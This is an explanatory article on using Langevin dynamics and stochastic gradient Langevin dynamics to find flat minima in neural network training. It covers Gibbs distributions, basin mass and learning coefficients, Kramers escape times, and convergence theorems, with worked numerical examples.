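# Langevin sampling from smoothed loss distributions as a way to find flat minima in deep learning

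## What are flat minima, Gibbs distributions and Langevin dynamics?

Langevin sampling trains neural networks by adding random noise to gradient descent, so that the weights keep moving through regions of low error instead of converging to one point. Several methods use it to look for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the error stays low even if the weights change slightly. Researchers hope that networks with such weights do better on data they have not seen. Interest in flat minima dates from neural network research in the 1990s, the Gibbs distribution comes from statistical physics, and Paul Langevin's equation originally described the motion of a particle hit by the molecules around it.

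### The loss and its minima

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as w. The loss f(w) is the average, over N training examples, of a score for how wrong the network's output is. Training means looking for a w with a low loss. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient ∇f(w), the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Because N can be in the millions, practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. A network generalises if it also does well on examples outside the training set.

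At a minimum every small move raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. The gradient is zero there, so the local shape depends on the second derivatives, which make up a matrix called the Hessian, H. For a small displacement δ away from the minimum,

f(w + δ) ≈ f(w) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. With a single weight, there is only one curvature. For example, a loss curve might have two equally deep valleys, a wide one with curvature 1 and a narrow one with curvature 100. Moving the weight by 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005 in the wide valley and by 0.5 in the narrow one. The wide valley is called a flat (or wide) minimum, and the narrow one a sharp minimum.

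The loss of a real network is flat in most directions and sharp in a few. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) computed the exact Hessian of a small handwritten-digit classifier with 47,658 weights at the end of training. About 94% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude below 10⁻⁴, while the largest was almost 40. A few were negative, down to −0.46, so the optimiser had not quite reached a minimum.

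A minimum has many curvatures, so comparing the flatness of two minima requires choosing a measure. Josz (2025) notes in *On the geometry of flat minima* that there is no agreed definition. Some researchers use the largest eigenvalue, some the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), and some the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays under a threshold. One of Josz's examples is a network with two weights and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever the weights multiply to 1, and the largest curvature at such a point is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points. The same problem affects any claim that one method finds flatter minima than another.

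### Why people want flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the classic argument for flat minima in a conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and followed it with the longer *Flat Minima* (1997). Their argument uses the minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp (1993) had already applied to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. The weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe than those at a sharp one, because they can be rounded to fewer digits without increasing the error much.

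Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made this exact by fitting a box around w, with half-width Δᵢ along weight i, inside which the training error stays below a set tolerance. The description length of the weights is then the sum of −log Δᵢ over all weights. With base-2 logarithms, doubling one Δᵢ shortens the description by one bit. Their algorithm minimised the training error plus a multiple of an approximation to this length. On a toy classification task with 200 noisy training points, ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, while ten ordinary ones ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The argument assumes that the minima of the training error lie near the weights that the full data would favour, and that those favoured regions are not themselves sharp.

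The other reason flat minima might generalise better is that they tolerate small shifts in the loss surface. The loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss. If its valley has the same curvature λ but is shifted by a distance s, a network at the bottom of the training valley has a loss on new data about ½λs² higher than at the bottom of the shifted valley. This difference is small when λ is small. Chaudhari and colleagues add that almost-flat regions also withstand noise in the data and in the network's internal activations. Neither argument settles whether flatter minima generalise better in practice.

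### The Gibbs distribution

Finding flat minima calls for some way to score whole regions of weights and not only single points. A probability distribution over the weights can do that. The Gibbs distribution has the density

p(w) = exp(−β f(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−β f(w)) dw.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution is concentrated on weights with low loss. If two settings of the weights have losses that differ by 0.1, the better one has 2.7 times the density of the other at β = 10 and about 22,000 times at β = 100. As β grows without limit, all the probability collapses onto the lowest point of the loss, if there is only one.

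Z is the normalising constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Computing it for a real network is infeasible because the integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Z must also be finite, which requires the loss to grow far from the origin. In the two-weight example, the integral diverges because the valley extends forever along both axes and narrows too slowly. Adding a penalty on large weights makes it converge.

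The Gibbs distribution can also be read as a Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is given the data. Suppose the loss f(w) is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answers, and that no setting of the weights is favoured in advance. Then exp(−N f(w)) is the probability of the whole training set, and the posterior is the Gibbs distribution at β = N. A training method can use a different β.

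### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics draws samples from the Gibbs distribution without ever computing Z. In the form that Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use, the weights follow

dw = −∇f(w) dt + √(2/β) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The gradient term slides the weights downhill and the noise term kicks them in random directions, harder when β is small. Z drops out because the equation uses only the slope of the log-density, and a constant factor has no slope.

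A computer has to take steps of some finite size h:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − h ∇f(wₖ) + √(2h/β) ξₖ,

with ξₖ a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The noise scales with √h because the variances of independent kicks add up. Halving the step doubles the number of kicks in a given stretch of time, so each kick must carry half the variance. With h = 0.01 and β = 50,000, the kick to each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.0006.

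Each of these steps still needs the gradient over the whole training set. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with the average gradient gₖ over a random minibatch:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − h gₖ + √(2h/β) ξₖ.

This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Welling and Teh target the posterior, so β = N, and their step size is 2h/N in the notation here. The minibatch also adds noise. If v is the variance of one component of gₖ, the minibatch noise has variance h²v per step, compared with 2h/β for the noise added deliberately, so it becomes negligible as h shrinks. Welling and Teh therefore let the step sizes fall towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and the weights can still travel any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The run behaves like SGD early on and like Langevin dynamics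 later. In a test with two parameters and 100 data points, using one example per step and 10,000 passes through the data, the samples closely matched a posterior with two separate peaks.

Why this amount of noise yields the Gibbs distribution takes only a short calculation. Imagine a large cloud of networks, each following the Langevin equation with its own random kicks, and let ρ(w, t) be the density of the cloud at time t. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

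∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇f + (1/β)∇ρ).

The first term in the bracket comes from networks sliding downhill, and the second from networks diffusing out of crowded places. If ρ = exp(−βf)/Z, the chain rule gives ∇ρ = −βρ∇f, so the second term equals −ρ∇f and cancels the first at every point, and ρ stops changing. Under suitable conditions on f, this is the only distribution that stays unchanged, and ρ converges to it from any reasonable start. *Deep Relaxation* (Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues, 2017) uses the same equation but writes the noise coefficient as β^(−1/2), without the 2. Taken literally, that gives exp(−2βf), so temperatures from different papers need checking before they are compared.

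### The three errors of SGLD

The cancellation is exact only in continuous time, with the full gradient, and after a long wait. SGLD has none of these, and a single quadratic valley, f(w) = ½λw², is enough to see the consequences. Its Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(βλ), so the flatter the valley, the wider the spread. An SGLD step multiplies the current position by 1 − hλ and adds the two kinds of noise, so the variance V goes from one step to the next as

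Vₖ₊₁ = (1 − hλ)² Vₖ + 2h/β + h²v.

The value at which it stops changing is

V = 2/(βλ(2 − hλ)) + hv/(λ(2 − hλ)).

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) derived this result in slightly different notation in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They also showed that the long-run mean is correct at any stable step size, so in this valley only the spread is wrong.

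The finite step size h multiplies the variance in a direction with curvature λ by 2/(2 − hλ). At h = 0.01, the variance is 0.5% too large in a direction with curvature 1 and 25% too large in one with curvature 40, which is about the steepest in the digit classifier. At h = 0.05, sampling no longer settles in that steep direction, so the sharpest curvature limits the step size for every other direction. An accept-or-reject test after each step, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, would remove the error, but it requires computing the loss on the whole training set, which SGLD is designed to avoid.

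The other term in V comes from minibatch noise, which adds roughly βhv/2 times the correct variance. With β = 50,000, h = 0.01 and v = 0.01, it adds 2.5 times the correct variance. At low temperatures, most of the randomness may therefore come from the minibatches, and the nominal β is a poor indicator of the actual spread.

One remedy is to inject less noise, because the minibatch already supplies some. Vollmer and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 1,000 data points. With minibatches of 200, it was more accurate than plain SGLD at every step size they used, but with minibatches of 10, plain SGLD was more accurate at large step sizes. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) applies a similar correction to neural networks. The correction can work only while the minibatch noise is smaller than the total noise the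 chain should have.

A third error comes from taking too few steps to remove the influence of the starting point. Each step multiplies that influence by 1 − hλ, so removing it takes on the order of 1/(hλ) steps. For h = 0.01, that means about a hundred steps at curvature 1 and a million at curvature 10⁻⁴, and most of the digit classifier's directions are flatter still. Smaller steps reduce the other two errors but increase this one, a trade-off that *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) also describes. Vollmer and colleagues showed that the mean squared error of an average over K steps is at most a constant times h² + 1/(Kh). The best h shrinks like K^(−1/3), and the error then falls like K^(−2/3), so taking a thousand times more steps makes the error a hundred times smaller.

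Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound the distance to the target distribution by a sum of three terms, one for each error. The minibatch term shrinks in proportion to h if very large gradient errors are rare enough (the fourth moment is finite). If only the variance is bounded, the term is guaranteed to shrink only in proportion to √h. The proof covers strongly convex losses, which form a single bowl whose curvature never drops below some positive number. Neural network losses have many valleys, and the bound does not include the time needed to cross between them.

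### Three uses of Langevin dynamics

How much these errors matter depends on how the chain is used. The simplest use is training, where one runs SGLD and keeps the final weights. Raginsky and colleagues justify this by showing that, at large β, a single draw from the Gibbs distribution is very likely to have close to the lowest loss. In a quadratic valley, each direction adds 1/(2β) to the expected loss whatever its curvature, so a network with d weights needs β well above d. For training, a wrong spread does little harm as long as the final weights are good.

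Langevin dynamics can also serve as an estimator inside another training method. Entropy-SGD runs a short chain near the current weights, averages the positions it visits, and moves the weights towards that average. The average gives an approximate gradient of local entropy, which is high where a large volume of nearby weights has low loss. The method needs only this local mean from the chain. In the quadratic valley, a coarse step and minibatch noise don't change the mean, so the main remaining source of error is running too few steps.

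The last use of Langevin dynamics is to sample many networks. Welling and Teh keep the points along the chain and average over them, weighting each by its step size. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) is a recent example of sampling networks this way. The spread of the samples is what matters in this use because it represents how uncertain the weights are, so a variance that is 25% too large directly affects the predictions.

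## Why does a Gibbs distribution give more weight to wide minima?

A Gibbs distribution gives more weight to wide minima because a region's total probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and a wide valley has more volume at low loss than an equally deep narrow one. A sampler that has run for long enough visits each region in proportion to that probability. The density at a single point depends only on the loss there, so it is the same at the bottom of both valleys. The claim in *Entropy-MCMC* (Li and Zhang, 2023) that most Bayesian samplers cannot distinguish flat from sharp minima of equal loss is therefore right for single points but not for regions.

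### The probability of a basin

A basin is the region around one minimum w\*. Its share of the probability is proportional to the integral of exp(−β f(w)) over the region, which is called its mass. At large β nearly all of the mass lies close to w\*, where the loss is approximately f_min + ½ δᵀHδ. Substituting this gives

mass ≈ exp(−β f_min) ∫ exp(−½β δᵀHδ) dδ.

Along the eigenvectors of H, the integral splits into d separate Gaussian integrals, one for each curvature λᵢ, and each equals √(2π/(βλᵢ)). Multiplying them together gives

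mass ≈ exp(−β f_min) · (2π/β)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2),

where det(H), the determinant, is the product of all the curvatures. This is the Laplace approximation. It requires every curvature to be positive, and the loss has to keep its bowl shape for at least a few multiples of 1/√(βλᵢ) in each direction.

When comparing two basins A and B of the same network, the middle factor cancels:

P(A)/P(B) ≈ √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp(β(f_B − f_A)).

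Of the two equally deep valleys with curvatures 1 and 100, the wide one is √100 = 10 times as probable. With two weights and the same curvatures in every direction, it is 100 times as probable, and with 100 weights it is 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) also argues that in high dimensions the larger of two equally deep basins has almost all the probability.

### Depth against width

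If the minima differ in depth, the logarithm of the mass shows the trade-off:

log mass ≈ −β f_min − ½ Σ log λᵢ + a constant shared by both basins.

The depth term grows in proportion to β, while the width term does not depend on β. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, describe this in physics terms. The loss is an energy, the width term is an entropy, and the most probable basin has the lowest free energy, f_min + (1/2β) Σ log λᵢ.

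Suppose a network has 100 parameters and two minima. The sharp one has loss 0 and curvature 100 in every direction, and the wide one has loss 0.05 and curvature 1. Relative to the sharp basin, the wide basin's log mass is higher by 50·ln 100, or about 230, because of its width, and lower by 0.05β because of its loss. The wide basin therefore has more mass when β is below about 4,600.

| β | More probable basin | Odds | Average loss above the bottom of either basin |
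|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wide | about 10⁷⁸ to 1 | 0.05 |
| 4,500 | wide | about 190 to 1 | 0.011 |
| 4,700 | sharp | about 115 to 1 | 0.011 |
| 50,000 | sharp | about 10⁹⁸⁶ to 1 | 0.001 |

The switch is abrupt because small changes in β are multiplied across many directions. The last column is d/(2β), the loss that the noise adds in a quadratic basin. This added loss limits how far one can lower β to favour width. At β = 1,000 the sampler is almost certainly in the wide basin, but its average loss there is 0.10, twice the loss at the bottom.

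The last row is the Bayesian posterior for a training set of 50,000 examples. The wide basin's disadvantage from its higher loss is 2,500 and its advantage from its width is only 230, so the sharp basin takes nearly all of the probability. Chaudhari and colleagues motivate Entropy-SGD with a drawing of a wide minimum beside a deeper, sharp one, and argue that the wide one has the higher marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over a spread of weights). The example shows that this does not hold for every pair of minima. Which minimum has the higher marginal likelihood depends on the loss gap, the curvatures, the number of directions and β.

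The width advantage grows with the number of directions. With 1,100 directions instead of 100, all else equal, it would be about 2,530, and the wide basin would be more probable than the narrow one even at β = 50,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the ratio of weights to training examples as the effective temperature. If a network grows along with its dataset, width keeps its influence however large the dataset becomes. Their argument assumes that the added directions have curvatures of a similar order, which is doubtful for real networks.

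Experiments give some support for the effect of temperature. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) derives the two-basin ratio for plain SGD, assuming that minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions. The temperature 1/β is then proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on images of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training fell as the learning rate rose relative to the batch size, which is the direction the formula predicts. However, they call the formula's assumptions too restrictive to carry over directly to practical training, so the experiment does not confirm the formula itself.

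### Equally deep minima

When two minima have the same loss, the exponential factor equals 1 and only the ratio of determinants remains. Raising β shrinks both basins' masses by the same factor, so the wide one keeps its advantage at every temperature. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) similarly concludes that under SGD, the long-run odds between two equally deep minima depend on neither the batch size nor the learning rate. This case matters because large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves many minima with nearly the same loss. But even a small difference in loss can cancel the width advantage. In the 100-direction example at β = 50,000, a gap of 0.0046 is enough.

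The formula compares only two basins at a time. If a loss surface has many more sharp minima than wide ones, the sharp ones can together hold most of the probability even though each holds little. Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that reordering the hidden units of a network leaves its function unchanged, so every minimum has many copies. A layer of ten units, for example, has about 3.6 million orderings. Two minima usually have the same number of copies, so the copies usually cancel from the ratio. But no such symmetry determines how many distinct sharp and wide solutions there are.

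The Gibbs distribution's preference for wide minima is partly a preference among weights that compute the same function, because it depends on width in weight space rather than in function space. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², for example, a short stretch of valley near (1, 1) has about seven times the mass of an equally long stretch near (10, 0.1), which computes the same function. This difference remains when the prior is held fixed, but *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that it cancels if the prior is rescaled along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a sharpness measure that corrects for such changes of weights, but notes that the basin's mass in the Laplace approximation still depends only on the ordinary Hessian.

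### Real networks have almost no curvature in most directions

Everything so far assumed that all the curvatures are comfortably above zero. That is untrue of the digit classifier that Chaudhari and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where about 94% of the eigenvalues are close to zero. They found similar spectra elsewhere:

- In a fully connected digit classifier with 50,890 weights, about 90% of the eigenvalues were at most 10⁻² in magnitude.
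- In a recurrent network with 32,640 weights, trained to generate text, almost 95% were below 10⁻⁵.
- For an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights, an exact Hessian was too expensive. They used the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight, and about 95% of its entries were at most 10⁻⁵.

The last measurement is the weakest because a matrix's diagonal entries are not its eigenvalues. The first three come from exact Hessians, but only for small networks.

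A curvature of zero makes the determinant zero and the Laplace mass infinite, but the formula fails well before that point. At β = 50,000, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁴ has a Gaussian spread of 0.45, and one with curvature 10⁻⁶ has a spread of 4.5. The loss is unlikely to stay quadratic over such distances. The estimated mass also becomes extremely sensitive to the eigenvalues that are hardest to measure. Halving the roughly 44,800 near-zero curvatures of the MNIST classifier would add about 15,500 to the log mass, enough to offset a loss difference of 0.31 at β = 50,000.

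Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with 1,320 weights, where about 10% of the eigenvalues came out slightly negative. They took the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue as an indication of the numerical error and discarded every eigenvalue smaller than that. This rule is sensible for ranking solutions, but the result is no longer the volume of the basin.

### The learning coefficient

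A better approach is to measure the volume directly. Let V(t) be the volume of weights around a minimum whose loss is less than t above f_min. For an ordinary quadratic bowl, V(t) is proportional to t^(d/2), since the radius in each direction grows like √t. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the general result, which covers minima with zero curvatures too. As t shrinks,

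V(t) ≈ c · t^κ,

sometimes with an extra power of −log t. The exponent κ is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold. It is usually written λ, which already stands for curvature here. Adding up thin shells of volume, each weighted by exp(−βt), gives the basin's mass:

mass ≈ exp(−β f_min) · c · Γ(κ + 1) · β^(−κ),

where Γ, the gamma function, contributes only a constant. In a quadratic bowl κ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the Laplace approximation, with the determinant inside c.

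Two examples from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, show how κ affects the volume. The loss w₁² + w₂² has κ = 1, so making the tolerance t 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has κ = 1/4, so the same change makes the volume only ten times smaller. When the loss is a single product of powers like this one, κ is the smallest reciprocal of an exponent. Lin (2010) uses this rule as the starting point for harder cases in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. Other losses need a change of variables that turns them into such products. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, does this for a three-weight neural network and finds κ = 3/4, half the 3/2 for a quadratic bowl.

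If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to κ, each direction in which the loss grows like the fourth power adds 1/4, and each completely flat direction adds nothing. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this kind of count to interpret κ as a measure of how many directions are free. For the MNIST classifier, treating the 94% of directions with near-zero curvature as exactly flat would give κ ≈ 1,430. Treating them as fourth-power directions would give about 12,600, and as quadratic ones about 23,800. All three cases are consistent with the Hessian spectrum, so the spectrum alone doesn't determine the volume. Researchers can estimate κ by sampling with SGLD, or measure the volume more directly, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does.

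The learning coefficient changes two of the earlier conclusions. First, the advantage of one minimum over another of equal depth is no longer fixed, but grows like β raised to the difference between their coefficients. If the coefficients differ by 10, this factor is about 10⁴⁷ at β = 50,000. Second, the noise adds about κ/β to the average loss instead of d/(2β). For the MNIST classifier at β = 50,000, that would be 0.03 if the near-zero directions are exactly flat, compared with 0.48 if they are all quadratic. A network with many flat directions can therefore have a low loss at a much higher temperature than you would expect from its number of weights.

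Depth still outweighs width at large enough β, because the depth term grows like β and the width term only like log β. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example, a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. One of its critical points (places where the gradient is zero) arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. The pentagon has κ = 7 and loss 0.06874, and the hexagon has κ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. The difference of 1.5 in κ comes from three parameters that are free in the pentagon and fixed in the hexagon. If the constants c and Γ(κ + 1) are ignored, the pentagon is more probable up to β ≈ 445 and the hexagon above that. Including the constants could move the crossover considerably, but the hexagon would still be more probable at large β.

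Watanabe's theorem requires bounded weights and a loss that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where no power series works. Josz adds that their low-loss regions generally have infinite volume, as in the two-weight example. Most of the theory also keeps the network fixed while the dataset grows. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, object that this does not directly apply to networks with more weights than examples. They derive bounds for finite datasets and more general losses, and apply them to ReLU networks. These bounds limit the average error of a Gibbs posterior, but do not predict which basin a particular training run will reach.

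### Where a sampler ends up

The volume argument applies to a sampler in equilibrium, one that has moved between basins often enough that its position no longer depends on where it started. Among minima of equal loss, such a sampler spends more time in those with more volume around them. The argument does not show that an actual run reaches equilibrium.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that other things influence where a run ends. They trained their 1,320-weight network on 500 small images of aeroplanes and cars, running SGD and a form of Langevin dynamics from 50 random starts each. The Langevin noise matched the minibatch noise in size for each weight but was independent between weights. Each run took 80,000 steps, followed by plain descent to a critical point. On average, SGD ended at wider solutions than Langevin dynamics, as measured by the truncated Hessian. The correlations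 between weights in minibatch noise therefore seem to have favoured wide minima.

The time needed to change basins is a more basic obstacle. According to *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the time Langevin dynamics takes to leave a basin grows exponentially with the basin's height but only polynomially with its width. A run can therefore stay in a deep, narrow basin long after the equilibrium odds start to favour a wide one.

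## Can Langevin dynamics reach wide minima in a realistic time?

Langevin dynamics can move from a sharp minimum to a wide one in a realistic time only if the loss barrier between them is not much higher than the temperature, 1/β. At temperatures low enough to train a network well, a barrier of a few thousandths can keep the weights in the sharp minimum for longer than any training run.

### Kramers' formula

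To get from one valley to another, the weights have to climb over the lowest pass between them. The top of the pass is a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in one direction and upwards in all the others. The barrier height Δf is the loss at the saddle minus the loss at the minimum. Under the Langevin equation, the average time to escape is

τ ≈ (2π/|μ|) · √(|det H_saddle| / det H_min) · exp(βΔf),

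where μ is the single negative curvature at the saddle. This is Kramers' formula. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews several derivations and notes that a full proof for more than one dimension came only in 2004.

The exponential factor arises because the Gibbs density at the saddle is exp(−βΔf) times the density at the minimum, so the weights rarely get that high. A sharp minimum has a large det H_min and little volume, which shortens the escape time. Low upward curvatures at the saddle also shorten it, because the weights can cross through a wider region. A small |μ| lengthens it, because the top of the barrier is flatter and the weights stay there longer.

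As an example, take a single weight with curvature 1 at the minimum and −1 at the saddle, and a step size of 0.01. The average number of steps to escape is then:

| β | Barrier of 0.001 | Barrier of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93,000 | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 14 million | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 50,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

For comparison, 200 passes through 50,000 examples in minibatches of 128 take about 78,000 steps. Escape times follow an exponential distribution, so a run that lasts a thousandth of the average escape time has only about a 0.1% chance of escaping.

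The width of a minimum affects the escape time much less than the height of the barrier does. Raising the curvature of the minimum from 1 to 100 makes the escape ten times faster, which at β = 50,000 is equivalent to lowering the barrier by 0.00005. The same factor of ten appears in the equilibrium odds between the two valleys, because the flows in both directions must balance, which makes each valley's probability proportional to its escape time. The time a sampler spends in each valley therefore reflects the difference in width only after it has crossed the barrier many times.

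### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Raginsky and colleagues proved that SGLD gets close to the lowest possible loss in a finite number of steps, under two main assumptions. One is smoothness, which means that the curvature never exceeds some fixed number. The other is dissipativity, which requires constants m > 0 and c ≥ 0 such that

w·∇f(w) ≥ m‖w‖² − c

for all w, so that gradient descent always pulls distant weights back towards the origin. The two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² violates both. Its curvature grows without limit along the valley, and the gradient on the valley floor is zero however far out the weights are. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², restores dissipativity in this example but not smoothness. Dissipativity remains a standard assumption, as Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, which proposes a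 version of SGLD that favours flat regions.

The theorem concerns the expected loss on new data, and how far it exceeds the best achievable value. Apart from constants, some logarithms and a further term for minibatch noise, the bound is the sum of

- β(β + d)²ε/G, for the distance between SGLD and the Gibbs distribution,
- (β + d)²/(GN), for the difference between the training data and new data, and
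- d log(β + 1)/β, for how far a Gibbs sample lies above the lowest training loss.

Here d is the number of weights, N is the number of training examples, and ε is a chosen accuracy. Reaching that accuracy takes about β(β + d)/(Gε⁴) steps, where G is the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of the starting point fades under the Langevin equation.

Even with G = 1, this bound is uninformative for most networks. The last term is again small only if β is well above d, and the middle term is then small only if N is much larger than d². For the digit classifier with 47,658 weights, d² is about 2.3 billion, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

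G can also be extremely small. Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate, which they call very conservative, allows 1/G to grow like exp(c(β + d)) for some constant c. If c were 1, the estimate would allow 1/G to be about 10⁴²⁰⁰⁰ for the digit classifier at β = 50,000. They point out that a problem with helpful structure might avoid the exponential dependence on d, but the exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima, for the same reason that exp(βΔf) appears in Kramers' formula.

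Their example of helpful structure is a smoothed loss, closely related to the one in Entropy-SGD, for which

1/G ≤ exp(4βγR²)/(βγ).

R limits the length of the weight vectors that enter the smoothing, and a smaller γ smooths over a wider neighbourhood. The number of weights does not appear directly, but R grows with it. If a typical weight in the digit classifier has size 0.05, R² must be at least 119. Keeping the exponent down to 10 then requires smoothing each weight with a standard deviation of about 7, which would blur away almost everything the network has learned.

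Later work has improved the rates, but they still depend on the spectral gap G. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) bounds the number of gradient evaluations for SGLD by d⁷/(G⁵ε⁵), up to logarithmic factors. For the digit classifier, d⁷ alone is about 6 × 10³².

Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, get a polynomial bound by requiring only that SGLD reach a target set once. Their bound on this hitting time depends on the worst bottleneck outside the target, meaning the region with the least probability on its surface relative to the probability inside. If the target consists of all approximate local minima, the loss has a descent direction at every other point, so no bottleneck is severe and the hitting time is polynomial in d. Chen, Du and Tong (2019), in *On Stationary-Point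 Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, tightened these bounds and showed that, under suitable conditions, the time to reach a point with almost zero gradient does not depend on d. But both papers count reaching a sharp minimum as a hit, so neither shows that SGLD finds wide ones.

The hitting-time analysis shows that SGLD escapes very shallow minima. Changing the loss by at most 1/β everywhere lowers the bottleneck measure by at most a factor of e², so dips that such a change would remove cannot trap SGLD for long. At β = 50,000, the change can be at most 0.00002. Zhang, Liang and Charikar use this result to escape minima that exist only in the training loss. They set β to 1/ν, where ν is the largest difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. A network with a training loss near 0 and a loss of 0.1 on new data would need β ≤ 10, a temperature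 far too high for training. They acknowledge that their analysis does not cover networks that fit the training data this closely.

### Does the noise in SGD work better?

Langevin noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), whereas minibatch noise is stronger in steep directions. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) conclude from this in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, while isotropic noise favours them only polynomially.

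Their derivation starts from the covariance matrix C of the minibatch gradient. Near a minimum, the average gradient is almost zero, so C is roughly the Fisher information matrix divided by the batch size b. If the loss is a negative log-probability, the Fisher matrix is also close to the Hessian H there, which gives C ≈ H/b. In a direction with curvature λ, SGD with learning rate h behaves like Langevin dynamics with an inverse temperature of 2b/(hλ). With h = 0.01 and b = 128, the inverse temperature is 25,600 at curvature 1 but only 640 at curvature 40.

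The escape rate is the flow of probability over the saddle divided by the probability inside the valley. Because the temperature now changes along the way, Xie and colleagues use the temperature at the minimum for a fraction s of the climb and the temperature at the saddle for the rest. The result is

τ ≈ (2π/|μ|) · exp[(2bΔf/h) · (s/λ + (1 − s)/|μ|)],

where λ is the curvature of the minimum along the escape direction. The determinants have dropped out because SGD spreads the weights equally in every direction, with variance h/(2b).

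Suppose the barrier is 0.003, μ = −10 and s = ½, with the same learning rate and batch size. SGD leaves a minimum with λ = 10 after about 140,000 steps, and takes about 10¹⁵ times as long to leave one with λ = 1. With isotropic noise, it would take √10 times as long if the minima differ only in λ.

A polynomial preference for flat minima can still be very strong. Under isotropic noise the advantage multiplies across directions, while in the SGD formula only the escape direction matters. If the two minima differ in curvature by a factor of 10 in each of 100 directions, isotropic noise favours the flat one by 10⁵⁰ to 1. SGD's advantage is that its temperature can be high in the steep directions without adding much to the loss. Isotropic noise would need β = 2,560 to match SGD's exponent for leaving the sharp valley, which would add at least 0.56 to the digit classifier's average loss by the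 learning-coefficient estimate. SGD's noise adds h·tr(H)/(4b), or about 0.004 if the trace of the Hessian is 200.

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that the weights settle within a valley before leaving it, and that the noise is Gaussian and weak compared with the barrier. At h = 0.01 and b = 128, the noise is weak enough only if the barrier is at least 0.00023 times the curvature.

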